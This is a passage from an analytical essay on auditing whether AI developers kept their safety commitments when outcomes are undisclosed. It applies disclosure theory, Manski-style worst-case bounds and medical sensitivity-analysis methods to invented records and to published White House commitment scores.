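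Suppose a fifth of the students have no transcript, for reasons unrelated to their grades, and showing one is free again. Students with grades below about 2.62 will now hide their transcripts. These students average 2.31, but those without transcripts average 3.0, so employers expect 2.62 from anyone who shows nothing. If more students lacked transcripts, students with higher grades would hide theirs too.

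Smith suggests that cost is the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, while Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders can't tell whether they do. A developer must know whether it runs an insider threat program, so if it has one and doesn't mention it, the reason is probably cost or indifference. But a developer that promised to prioritise research on societal risks may have tried without producing anything that would convince an outsider.

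Grossman offered a partial solution for qualities that a seller can't easily demonstrate. The seller can guarantee an outcome that both sides can later observe, such as a car not breaking down. Sellers of bad cars would lose money on the guarantee, so buyers should be suspicious of anyone who refuses to offer it. An AI developer that doesn't want to describe its defences could agree to pay a large penalty if someone steals its model weights. This would only work if outsiders were likely to find out about a theft, and the developer might want to hide one. Grossman was surprised that such guarantees weren't more common, and noted that he couldn't buy theft insurance from the company that sold him a burglar alarm.

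### How likely is it that a silent company kept its promise?

A simple calculation replaces the assumption that silence always means the worst. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a company kept a certain commitment, before anyone looks at what it published. If it kept the commitment, it can show proof, and does so, with probability *h*. If it broke the commitment, it stays silent. Then the probability that a silent company kept its promise is

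0.7(1 − *h*) / [0.7(1 − *h*) + 0.3].

For example, suppose companies kept 70 of 100 such commitments and broke 30. If *h* is 0.6, companies prove that they kept 42. They stay silent about the other 28 and the 30 they broke. The chance that a company kept a commitment it is silent about is therefore 28 in 58, or 48%.

The table also shows the results for other starting probabilities.

| Chance of proof if kept (*h*) | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
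|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 62% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 31% |

When a commitment is easy to prove, silence is strong evidence of a breach. *h* is 1 for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, and close to 1 for rewards to outsiders who report flaws. It therefore makes sense to score silence on either as failure. For weight security, *h* may be low, in which case an auditor should hardly change their mind when a company says nothing.

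An auditor usually doesn't know *h* and can't work it out from the public record alone. Only one of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues studied indicated that it had an insider threat program. Suppose for simplicity that all sixteen were equally likely to have a program and equally likely to mention it if they did. If 70% had programs but only about 9% of those mentioned them, the chance that a silent company had one would be 68%. If only about 10% had programs and 60% of those mentioned them, the chance would be 4%. In both cases, we would expect about one company in sixteen to mention a program, so the auditor needs other evidence to choose between them, such as how freely companies in other industries discuss similar programs.

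Auditors can make silence more informative by asking direct questions. Companies disclosed more when the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked them to. If a direct question raises *h* from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance that a silent company kept its promise falls from 62% to 32%. The question should be easy to answer. A company can confirm that it has an insider threat program without explaining how the program works, so refusing to confirm it is more suspicious than refusing to give details.

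### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on readers treating silence with suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a two-player laboratory game. The sender decided whether to disclose private information, and the receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs.

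Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The mistake was mostly made by receivers, many of whom were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

People who read about AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback, because they seldom find out what a silent company was hiding. They may therefore be too trusting, although the experiment can't show how large the error is for professional auditors. In the example with *h* at 0.6, a reader who ignored the silence would still put the chance that the company had kept its promise at 70%, when the correct figure is 48%. If companies expect readers to make this mistake, those with bad news have a good reason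 to say nothing.

Real companies also provide evidence that unravelling can take time. In *Learning to Disclose*, Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) studied American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when no law required them to publish their earnings. In March 1895, a leading financial newspaper, the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, launched a quarterly supplement that reported on nearly all of them. About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost 100% did so by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies still silent, the better ones tended to disclose first, so the silent group got worse each quarter, as the theory predicts.

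The researchers think many companies at first failed to work out how others would behave. In the example with grades, a student who expects everyone else to disclose at random will show a transcript only if it is above the overall average of 3.0. A student who expects others to reason that way will realise that silent students average 2.5, and will disclose anything above that. One more step of reasoning lowers the threshold to 2.25. Bourveau and colleagues estimated that companies reasoned further ahead in the later supplements, but acknowledge that other models of learning could produce a similar pattern.

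The streetcar companies were close to an ideal case for drawing conclusions from silence. Investors could assume that a company knew its own earnings, the newspaper's subscribers paid for the supplement, and the newspaper worked hard to check its figures. All the companies also reported the same kind of number in the same place every quarter. AI developers have no equivalent for most safety commitments. A regular survey with standard questions might encourage disclosure, but it would not guarantee it. xAI, for example, stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

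### When outsiders find the breaches

The discussion so far has assumed that the company is the only source of information and that its broken promises stay hidden. But journalists, watchdogs and whistleblowers also reveal outcomes, mostly breaches. If they are the main source, the public record will look worse than the company's actual conduct.

The invented developer from earlier kept 24 of its 40 commitments. If outsiders uncover three quarters of the broken ones but only a quarter of the kept ones become public, the record will contain 6 kept and 12 broken commitments. The resolved-only rate will be 33%, although the true keep rate is 60%.

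Silence has a different meaning in this situation. Let *k* now be the starting probability that the company kept a promise, while *a* and *b* are again the chances that a kept and a broken promise become public. The probability that the company kept a promise about which nobody has said anything is

*k*(1 − *a*) / [*k*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *k*)(1 − *b*)].

If *k* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.6, this gives 48% when breaches never become public, as in the earlier calculation. When *b* is also 0.6, the probability stays at 70%, so the silence is not evidence either way. When *b* is 0.9, the probability rises to 90%, because a breach would probably have become public by now.

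In most cases, *b* is probably lower than that. Journalists overlooked nearly all the missed climate targets, and critics of AI developers often rely on what the companies publish. Outsiders are likely to be best at noticing breaches that leave public traces, such as a missed deadline or a missing report, and worst at noticing abandoned internal programs.

Companies also sometimes report their own failures. Smith notes that managers release bad news more often than the standard models can explain, possibly because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. OpenAI's admission that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of a formal report on safeguards may be an example, though nobody outside the company knows its motive.

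An auditor should therefore note who first made each outcome public. If most of the kept promises come from company announcements and most of the broken ones come from watchdogs, the record combines two biased samples. The biases would cancel out only if *a* and *b* were equal, which the auditor has no reason to expect.

### Can an auditor assume that the hidden outcomes are worse?

*Monotone disclosure* is the assumption that companies kept their hidden commitments no more often than their visible ones. It is much weaker than the conclusion of the unravelling argument, because it can still hold when a company kept most of its hidden commitments. An auditor who can defend this assumption can narrow the range of possible keep rates.

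The assumption is equivalent to *a* ≥ *b*. The earlier formula multiplies the true odds of "kept" by *a*/*b* to get the odds among visible commitments. For hidden commitments, the multiplier is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If kept commitments are more likely to become public, the first multiplier is above 1 and the second is below 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, both multipliers are 1, so the visible and hidden rates are the same.

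Monotone disclosure is most plausible when a company controls the evidence about a commitment, can share it easily and safely, and benefits from good publicity. The antidepressant trials and abandoned climate targets support it under these conditions, since the hidden results were worse than the visible ones. Promises to run a routine safety test or fund a research program probably meet these conditions, unless outsiders are especially likely to discover a breach.

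Silence about weight security reveals much less, because a company can have as good a reason to hide excellent defences as poor ones. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke another party into harming the company. In some of the model's equilibria, the company discloses only moderately good news. If security works like this, the silent companies include both the best and the worst, and on average they could be better or worse than the companies that disclose. Monotone disclosure, in which better news is more likely to be disclosed, also fails if a law requires companies to report security incidents but not successful protection, since breaches will then be disclosed more often than successes.

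Even if the assumption holds for every type of commitment, it can fail when an auditor combines the types. In this invented example, a company has made 20 promises about reporting and 20 about security.

| Type | Kept among visible | Kept among hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 9 of 17 (53%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Security | 3 of 3 (100%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| All | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

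Within each type of promise, the company kept hidden promises less often than visible ones. But overall it kept hidden promises more often, because it kept security promises more often than reporting promises, and most security promises are hidden. An auditor should therefore justify assuming monotone disclosure separately for each type of promise, and should not assume it where secrecy or outside investigation could reverse the pattern.

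## Bounding the share of commitments kept

An auditor who can't justify any assumption about a company's silence can still calculate the lowest and highest share of its commitments the company could have kept. The auditor can then narrow this range by adding assumptions one at a time, which shows readers how much of the answer comes from the evidence and how much from each assumption. Economists call this approach *partial identification* because the evidence rules out some values but leaves more than one possible.

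### Worst-case bounds

Suppose there is enough evidence to resolve a share *p* of a company's triggered commitments, and the company kept a share *r* of those (the resolved-only rate). It kept some unknown share *h* of the rest. Its keep rate *k* is then

*k* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

The auditor can read *p* and *r* off the record, but knows only that *h* lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the company broke every unresolved commitment and 1 if it kept them all. Therefore

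*pr* ≤ *k* ≤ *pr* + (1 − *p*).

These are the *worst-case bounds*. The economist Charles Manski began developing this kind of analysis in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026), he calls it "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) retells the original example, in which researchers interviewed homeless people and wanted to know how many had a home six months later, but couldn't find everyone again. If they had found 60 out of 100 people, 30 of them with a home, the share of the whole group with a home would have been between 30% and 70%.

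The width of the range is 1 − *p*, the share of outcomes that are missing, no matter how good the visible record looks. Molinari also proves that the bounds are *sharp*, which means every value between them is consistent with the evidence, so no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

### A record of 40 commitments

Consider a new invented developer with the following record.

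| Code | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Kept | 18 |
| Broken | 4 |
| Undisclosed | 10 |
| Undecidable | 5 |
| Not triggered | 3 |

The developer has 37 triggered commitments, and 22 of them have a settled outcome. It kept 18 of those 22, so the resolved-only rate is 82%. If none of the other 15 counts as kept, the keep rate is 18 in 37, or 49%. If all 15 do, it is 33 in 37, or 89%.

Leaving out the five undecidable commitments puts the share kept between 18 of 32 (56%) and 28 of 32 (88%). The uncertainty in this narrower range is only about facts that an inspector could discover. An auditor can report both this range and the wider one, as long as readers can tell which is which.

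Both ranges exclude the three commitments coded as not triggered. If the auditor has only the company's word that their conditions haven't been met, all three might have been triggered, and the company might have broken or kept all of them. The wider range would then become 45% to 90%.

The visible part of this record, 18 kept and 4 broken, matches an earlier example in which the developer had actually kept 60% of its 40 triggered commitments. The worst-case bounds for that developer would be 45% and 90%. This range is wide, but it includes the true rate, which the resolved-only rate overstates.

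### Why a longer list doesn't help

A larger record would not narrow the worst-case range if the same share of outcomes were missing. If the 22 resolved commitments were a random sample, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either side of 82%. With 100 times as many commitments, the margin would shrink to less than two points, so the auditor could be more confident about the share kept among resolved commitments. But the worst-case range without the undecidable commitments would still be 56% to 88%.

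Opinion polls have the same weakness. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, note that pollsters have focused on sampling error, even though very few of the people they contact respond. They propose reporting a *total margin of error* that also allows for the people who didn't answer. The ordinary margin is even less useful to an auditor of commitments, because the list is supposed to contain all of a developer's commitments, not a sample of them.

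Molinari advises looking for better data, meaning data with fewer gaps. For the invented developer, learning one undisclosed outcome narrows the 56–88% range by about three points, whether the commitment was kept or broken. Adding 100 commitments with the same proportion of undisclosed outcomes doesn't narrow the range.

### Lowering the top of the range

The first assumption to try is monotone disclosure, under which the developer kept its undisclosed commitments at no higher a rate than its visible ones. It kept 82% of the visible ones, so it kept at most 82% of the ten undisclosed ones. This lowers the top of the range for the 32 commitments that have an answer from 88% to 82%. The resolved-only rate is then an upper bound on the keep rate rather than an estimate of it.

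The bottom of the range stays at 56%, because the developer could still have broken all ten under this assumption. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) got a similar one-sided result. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Without assumptions about everyone else, almost any infection rate was consistent with the data. But testing sites mostly accepted people with symptoms or a known contact, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested ones. They also allowed for tests that missed infections. The top of the range for Illinois fell from nearly 100% to 51.7%, while the bottom remained at 0.1%.

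Manski and Molinari's bounds were still informative. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the bounds implied that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died, because many infections were missing from the official count.

The argument for monotone disclosure, that companies prefer to publicise good news, does not apply to the undecidable commitments, whose meaning nobody can settle. If the auditor applies the assumption only to the ten undisclosed commitments, the top of the range for all 37 falls from 89% to 84%. To lower it to 82%, the auditor must also assume that a fair reader would count no more than 82% of the undecidable commitments as kept. That is debatable, since a vague promise may be very easy to keep on a generous reading.

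The assumption should also hold for each type of commitment separately. Suppose 20 of the 32 commitments are on reporting (14 kept, 3 broken and 3 undisclosed) and 12 are on security (4 kept, 1 broken and 7 undisclosed). Applying each type's visible rate to its undisclosed commitments gives an upper bound of 81%, compared with 82% when the types are pooled, so separating them hardly matters here.

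### Raising the bottom

To raise the bottom of the range, the auditor has to argue that some outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to whether the developer kept the commitments. Suppose four of the seven hidden security commitments concern details that could help a thief, and the developer never publishes such details, whatever they would show. The auditor might then treat those four outcomes as missing at random and assume that the developer kept them at the same rate as the visible ones, 82%. That adds about 3.3 kept commitments to the 18 already known. The bottom of the range rises from 49% to 57% for all 37 commitments, and from 56% to 66% for the 32 that remain when the undecidable ones are excluded.

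This narrower range is less certain than the worst-case bounds. The developer could have broken all four commitments by chance, even if its secrecy had nothing to do with the outcomes, and only the worst-case bounds allow for that.

Medical researchers have used reasons for missing data in much the same way. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, studied a survey of HIV in rural Malawi whose interviewers recorded why each test result was missing. Some people had refused to answer or were in hospital, which could well be related to HIV. Others had moved away, or the survey staff had been careless with the data. Jiang and Ding treated only these last two reasons as unrelated to HIV, which narrowed the ranges for the share of people with HIV by more than 50%.

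They assumed that the people with harmless gaps resembled the whole population, not just the people with results. If the developer's four secret commitments likewise resemble its whole list, the auditor can leave them out. The lower bound is then 18 out of 33, or 55%, instead of 57%. It is lower because the whole list includes the other hidden commitments, which the developer may have broken.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that harmless gaps resemble the visible outcomes after adjusting for other observed differences. This assumption leads to the 57%. Which assumption suits the developer depends on how its secrecy works. A blanket rule against discussing security hides commitments the developer would gladly have announced as well as those it would have concealed anyway. The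 affected commitments should then resemble the whole list, so 55% is the safer figure.

Rubinstein and colleagues also show that a researcher needs to know only how many gaps could be harmful, not which ones. In their invented trial, a treatment raises patients' risk of a bad outcome by 17 percentage points, but about a fifth of the outcomes are missing. The worst-case range for the effect is −7 to 35 points, so it doesn't show whether the treatment does harm. Assuming that patients with harmful gaps were at least as much at risk as the others narrows the range to between about 0 and 33 points. If at most 80% of the gaps are harmful, it is 3 to 29 points. An auditor could similarly argue that at least four of a developer's 15 gaps are harmless without saying which ones.

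It is hard to tell whether a security reason is credible, because a company could give the same reason for every embarrassing silence. The auditor should look for a secrecy rule that the company adopted before it knew the outcomes and has applied to both good and bad results. If the company announces its successful security audits and cites secrecy about the rest, the auditor shouldn't treat its silence as harmless.

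The table shows how the range changes at each step. The first three rows add one assumption at a time, and the last two are alternative versions of the final step.

| Assumption | All 37 triggered | Without the 5 undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49–89% | 56–88% |
| Monotone disclosure for the undisclosed commitments | 49–84% | 56–82% |
| Same ceiling for the undecidable commitments | 49–82% | 56–82% |
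| Four harmless gaps that resemble the visible commitments | 57–82% | 66–82% |
| Four harmless gaps that resemble the whole list | 55–82% | 64–82% |

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A reader who accepts monotone disclosure but doubts the security excuse can use the result in the third row. If an auditor published only the fourth row, that reader would have to reject the result or redo the analysis.

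### Other ways to narrow the range

An auditor could also assume that the developer keeps different types of promises equally often. Its reporting commitments give a range of 70% to 85%, and its security commitments give a range of 33% to 92%. If the developer keeps both types at the same rate, that rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 70% and 85%. Manski illustrates this method with three doctors whose patients have survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If patients have the same chance of survival with each doctor, the rate must be between 50% and 60%. For the developer, however, the assumption is hard to believe. Anyone can see whether a company publishes a report, so the company has more reason to keep that promise than one about internal security.

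Timing can fill some gaps without any assumption about motives. HIV infection is permanent, so Jiang and Ding could infer that a person who tested negative in a later survey had also been negative in an earlier one. Similarly, if a developer admits in June that it hasn't finished a test it promised for March, it missed the deadline, even if it said nothing in March.

Another option is to find an outside signal that tends to differ between kept and broken promises. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, tried this with customer-service ratings, which many customers never submit. They used a language model to roughly measure customers' satisfaction from their conversations. In tests on real conversations with simulated gaps, this narrowed the ranges for the average rating by about 89%. Among equally satisfied customers,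 the measurements had to be unrelated to whether a customer left a rating, but they didn't have to be accurate.

For a safety commitment, the signal could be job advertisements for the staff who would carry it out. Suppose these advertisements accompany 80% of the commitments known to have been kept and 20% of those known to have been broken. If they accompany half of the commitments whose outcomes are hidden, the developer probably kept about half of those. But a secretive company might hide its hiring along with its results, and four broken commitments are far too few to establish the 20% figure.

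### Ranges for the White House scores

Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for each indicator it had documented and zero for the rest. Suppose that each documented indicator is a commitment kept, and that we don't know whether the undocumented ones were kept. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, so it would have kept between 83% and 100% of its commitments. Apple scored 4, so it would have kept between 13% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so the scores don't establish that OpenAI keeps a larger share of its commitments than Apple.

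The scoring has no code for a broken promise, so the top of every company's range is 100%, and no company can rank above another on this reading. Ranking the companies would require an assumption that connects them, such as that they all kept the same share of their undocumented commitments. The company with the higher score would then also have the higher keep rate, unless that share was 100%. But some companies are more secretive than others, so this is a strong assumption.

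The zeros for public reporting are more informative because an auditor can code a missing report as a broken promise to publish. OpenAI has two such zeros and Apple has six. Coding them this way makes OpenAI's range 83–93% and Apple's 13–80%, so the ranges no longer overlap.

This result is fragile because OpenAI's lowest possible total, 25 indicators, is only one more than Apple's highest. Wang and colleagues gave Apple one of its six zeros for reporting safety evaluations, but their note on that score says that Apple did report some. Giving Apple the point would raise its highest total to 25, equal to OpenAI's lowest. But they also note that Apple's bug bounty doesn't cover AI systems. If the auditor codes both indicators on rewards as broken too, Apple's highest total falls to 22 (73%), or 23 (77%) with the disputed point, and OpenAI ranks higher either way. This comparison assumes that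 Apple's models are powerful enough for the promises to apply to them.

### When the lower figure is too high

The bottom of a range is reliable only if the company kept every commitment it is credited with keeping. Wang and colleagues' scores include at least two kinds of credit that don't meet this standard.

Automatic credit for promises that don't apply can make the lower bound too high. Palantir scores 47% with that credit and 30% without it. A true keep rate of 35% would be consistent with the evidence, but a range starting at 47% would exclude it.

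The other is credit for promises that the company's own conduct may contradict, such as Meta's promise to protect children. If an auditor codes that promise as undecidable, it counts as kept only in Meta's upper bound, and the lower bound falls from 67% to 63%.

The next table gives the ranges before and after these corrections. The last column counts missing public reports as broken promises, leaves out the promises that the scorers judged inapplicable to Anthropic and Palantir, and treats Meta's promise on children as undecidable.

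| Company | Undocumented means unknown | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83–100% | 83–93% |
| Anthropic | 80–100% | 77–100% |
| Meta | 67–100% | 63–93% |
| Palantir | 47–100% | 30–83% |
| Apple | 13–100% | 13–80% |

Most companies still can't be ranked. OpenAI's range lies inside Anthropic's, for example, so either company could have the better record.

Even the corrected figures rely on what the companies say about themselves. Manski and Molinari handled a similar problem, inaccurate tests, by putting a range on the tests' accuracy as well as on the untested population. An auditor can do the same with company claims. If as many as two of the invented developer's 18 kept commitments might rest on false or exaggerated announcements, the bottom of its range falls from 56% to 50%. An auditor who has independently confirmed all 18 doesn't need this allowance.

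### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

Statisticians have long objected that such bounds are too wide. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later concluded that it produced values too large to be useful. Jiang and Ding report that Donald Rubin, who devised the standard framework for missing data, also found such bounds too wide. Part of the objection is that the extremes are unrealistic, since it would be strange if a company had broken every promise it was silent about, or kept every one.

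That is true, but the bounds don't imply that the extremes are likely. An auditor who thinks the extremes are unrealistic can explain why and narrow the range, as in the steps above. Without such an argument, a narrower range would reflect only the auditor's wish for a clearer answer. Manski calls the temptation to give such an answer the "lure of incredible certitude".

The width of the range also measures how much of the record the company has not shown. A range of 13% to 100% reveals little about Apple's conduct, but it shows that Apple documented very little of what it promised. For the invented developer, the range across all 37 commitments is 41 points wide, with 27 points from undisclosed outcomes and 14 from vague wording. Publishing more would reduce the first part, and writing clearer promises would reduce the second in future. A wide range doesn't necessarily mean the company is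 at fault, since some secrecy is justified and the auditor may have overlooked a document.

Ranges also give developers less to gain from hiding failures. If the developer had concealed one of its four broken commitments, its resolved-only rate would have risen from 82% to 86%. Its worst-case range, without the undecidable commitments, would have widened from 56–88% to 56–91%. The lower bound, which a cautious reader should look at first, would not have changed.

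Even a wide range can settle some questions. The range of 56% to 88% shows that the developer kept more than half of the commitments that have an answer. A government that required 90% could also conclude, without further evidence, that the developer had fallen short.

When the range doesn't settle the question, people can still decide without knowing the exact rate. Manski recommends methods such as *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose a government would want to inspect a developer whose keep rate is below 75%, and a wrong decision is worse the further the true rate is from 75%. Not inspecting would be wrong by at most 19 points, if the true rate is 56%, while inspecting would be wrong by at most 13, if it is 88%. Minimax regret therefore favours an inspection, whereas a government that relied on the resolved-only rate of 82%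 would decide against one.

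## Testing conclusions against assumptions about the hidden record

Sensitivity analysis avoids both trusting the visible record and assuming the worst. The auditor recalculates the keep rate under assumptions about the hidden commitments that range from mild to severe, and looks for the point where a conclusion changes. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* (Mavridis and White, 2019) recommends this to medical researchers because nobody can test whether outcomes are missing at random.

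The invented developer from the previous section kept 18 of its 37 triggered commitments and broke 4. Another 10 are undisclosed and 5 are undecidable. We first assume that all 15 unresolved commitments have a hidden answer.

### How much worse are the hidden commitments?

In clinical trials, some patients drop out before anyone records whether they improved. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, proposed describing these patients with an *informative missingness odds ratio*. For commitments, the ratio is

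odds that the developer kept a hidden commitment / odds that it kept a visible one.

The developer kept 18 of the 22 visible commitments and broke 4, so the visible odds of keeping a commitment are 4.5. If the odds for the 15 hidden commitments are one fifth of that, or 0.9, the developer kept about 47% of them, or 7.1. Adding those to the 18 gives 25.1 kept out of 37, or 68%.

| Odds ratio | Share of hidden commitments kept | Keep rate |
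|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 1/2 | 69% | 77% |
| 1/5 | 47% | 68% |
| 1/10 | 31% | 61% |
| 0 | 0% | 49% |

A ratio of 1 gives the resolved-only rate, and a ratio of 0 gives the bottom of the worst-case range. As the ratio grows without limit, the keep rate approaches the top of that range, 89%.

Scorers who count silence as failure use a ratio of 0. Researchers who study ways to quit smoking often do the same by assuming that everyone who dropped out of a study is still smoking. Higgins and colleagues note that even there, few people would believe that everyone who quits reports back.

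### Finding the tipping point

The claim that this developer kept at least 70% of its commitments holds at a ratio of one half and fails at one fifth. The threshold is just below one quarter, where the developer would have kept slightly more than half of its hidden commitments. For the claim to hold, it must have kept at least 8 of the 15.

The next table gives the tipping points for several claims. The last column uses a different measure, η, which the next subsection explains.

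| Claim about the keep rate | Hidden commitments it must have kept | Fails if the odds ratio is below | Fails if η is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 1 of 15 | 1/130 | 4.5 |
| At least 60% | 5 of 15 | 1/12 | 3.0 |
| At least 70% | 8 of 15 | 1/4 | 1.9 |
| At least 80% | 12 of 15 | 3/4 | 1.1 |

The claim that the developer kept at least 50% of its commitments is very robust, since it is false only if the developer broke nearly all the commitments it was silent about. But the claim that it kept at least 80% is fragile, because it would be false if the developer kept its hidden commitments even slightly less often than its visible ones.

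A tipping point is useful to readers who disagree about the hidden record. A reader who trusts the developer and one who doesn't can agree that the 70% claim requires 8 of 15, and then argue about whether 8 is plausible.

### Correcting for selective disclosure

The odds ratio describes how the hidden commitments turned out, but an auditor may find it easier to think about how they came to be hidden. Researchers who study publication bias, the tendency of successful studies to get published more often than failures, have developed methods for this.

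Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, assume that favourable, statistically significant results are η times as likely to be published as other results. They correct for this by giving each of the other results η times its usual weight. The same method works for commitments if we assume that kept commitments are η times as likely to become public as broken ones, so that η is the ratio *a*/*b* from the earlier formula.

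If η is 3, each visible broken commitment stands for three times as many commitments as each visible kept one. The four broken commitments then count as 12, and the corrected keep rate is 18 in 30, or 60%. In general, it is

18 / (18 + 4η).

At η = 1, the formula gives the resolved-only rate of 82%. At η = 2, it gives 69%, just under the claimed 70%.

The two measures describe the same gap differently, and their values aren't interchangeable. For this record, an η of 3 corresponds to an odds ratio of about one twelfth, so an auditor who switches measures also needs to convert the range.

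### Why a full list limits the damage

The older antidepressants had a ratio, η, of 15. Putting that into the formula gives a keep rate of 18 in 78, or 23%, far below the worst case of 49%. This happens because an η of 15 requires at least 78 triggered commitments, and the developer has only 37.

If the total is known to be 37, η can't exceed 4.75. At that value, the four visible broken commitments represent 19 broken commitments, which add to the 18 kept ones to make 37. Every kept commitment is then visible and all 15 hidden ones are broken, so the rate equals the worst case of 49%. A higher η would mean that more than 100% of the kept commitments had become public. Similarly, Higgins and colleagues prefer an odds ratio because it can never produce a probability below zero or above one.

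An auditor without a full list has no such limit. The same 18 kept and 4 broken commitments could be the visible part of a list of 37 or 200, and with a large enough η the keep rate could be close to zero. Counting the hidden commitments limits how much they could change the keep rate, even if the auditor never learns how any of them turned out.

Copas and Jackson showed in 2004 that a similar limit applies to medical studies. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, restate the result. If researchers know what share *p* of all studies was published, they can calculate the largest possible bias in the average result. When all studies are equally precise, it is

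σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / *p*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the study results, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on that curve with a share *p* of its area to the left. If 10% of studies are missing, the bias is at most about 0.2σ. If half are missing, it is at most 0.8σ, and if 90% are missing, 1.8σ. Researchers seldom know how many studies are missing, so *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) describes trying a range of plausible values.

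This limit depends on the assumption that more precise studies, which are usually larger, are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues found that the assumption can fail when publication depends on statistical significance. They reanalysed Copas and Jackson's example, 14 trials of steroids for preventing deaths among premature infants, and found that the bias exceeded the supposed maximum under several common models of publication bias. Hu and colleagues proposed a wider limit, which was one to three times as wide as the original in most of their simulations.

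A "worst case" is therefore only the worst of the possibilities that the assumptions allow. The 49% figure for the invented developer doesn't depend on any assumption about disclosure, but it holds only if the list is complete and the codes are correct.

### What these methods found in medicine

Higgins and colleagues tested their method on 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Among patients whose outcomes were recorded, those who took the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those who took a placebo. But two trials that carried about half the weight in this average were missing 41% and 50% of their outcomes.

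The researchers then assumed that the missing patients in each group had either double or half the odds of improvement of the other patients. The estimate ranged from 1.41 to 1.76, and the drug's benefit remained statistically significant in every case. Only the most extreme assumption, that all the missing patients on haloperidol had failed to improve and all those on placebo had improved, overturned this result. The conclusion that haloperidol works was robust, but the size of the benefit was less certain.

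Missing outcomes can also hide a benefit. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered* combined four trials of drugs that trigger ovulation. The odds of pregnancy were 1.23 times as high with the drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same method gave estimates from 1.04 to 1.47, and the highest was significant. The evidence was therefore too weak to show whether the drugs work.

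Rubinstein and colleagues looked for tipping points in the insurance records of 11,618 older Americans with schizophrenia. More than a fifth of the outcomes were missing for every drug. Patients on haloperidol appeared to have a risk of diabetes 11.8 percentage points lower than patients on other antipsychotics. If patients with harmful gaps in their records had a higher risk than the rest, this difference held as long as no more than 40% of the gaps were harmful. In a separate calculation, those patients would have needed at least 10.7 times the usual risk to account for the difference. For quetiapine, the figures were 17% and 1.7 times. The apparent reductions in psychiatric hospital stays were much more fragile, and even the largest held only if no more than 5% of the gaps were harmful.

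Mathur and VanderWeele reanalysed 50 trials of a group of cancer drugs that seemed to slow the disease. The original researchers had used a standard test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, and found no significant publication bias. But if favourable results were only twice as likely to be published as other results, the benefit would no longer be statistically significant. The estimated benefit would disappear entirely if they were eight times as likely to be published.

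By contrast, no value of η could explain away a small association between violent video games and aggression in 75 studies. Even the 27 studies without a favourable significant result showed a weak association on average. An auditor's keep rate can't be robust in the same way, because a broken commitment adds nothing to the number kept. The rate has a minimum above zero only because the list of commitments is finite and some were definitely kept.

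### Commitments with no hidden answer

The calculations so far treat the five undecidable commitments as if an inspector could determine whether they were kept. If the auditor leaves them out, 32 commitments remain, and an odds ratio of 0.2 gives a keep rate of 71% instead of 68%. The 70% claim then fails only if the ratio is below about 0.17.

If the auditor keeps vague promises in the denominator but gives no credit for them, the claim is much weaker. Even if the developer kept its ten undisclosed commitments as often as its visible ones, the rate would be only 71%, and the claim would fail once the ratio fell below 0.84. How the auditor treats vague promises can matter more than a large change in the assumption about disclosure. The auditor should choose the treatment in advance and also show the result under the alternative.

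### Mistakes in the coding

The formulas also assume that the visible commitments are coded correctly. Suppose again that the developer broke two of the 18 commitments coded as kept. The corrected visible record is then 16 kept and 6 broken.

| Visible record | Resolved-only rate | Odds ratio of 1/5 | η of 3 | 70% claim fails if the odds ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 kept, 3 broken | 86% | 74% | 68% | 0.13 |
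| 18 kept, 4 broken | 82% | 68% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 16 kept, 6 broken | 73% | 57% | 47% | 0.73 |

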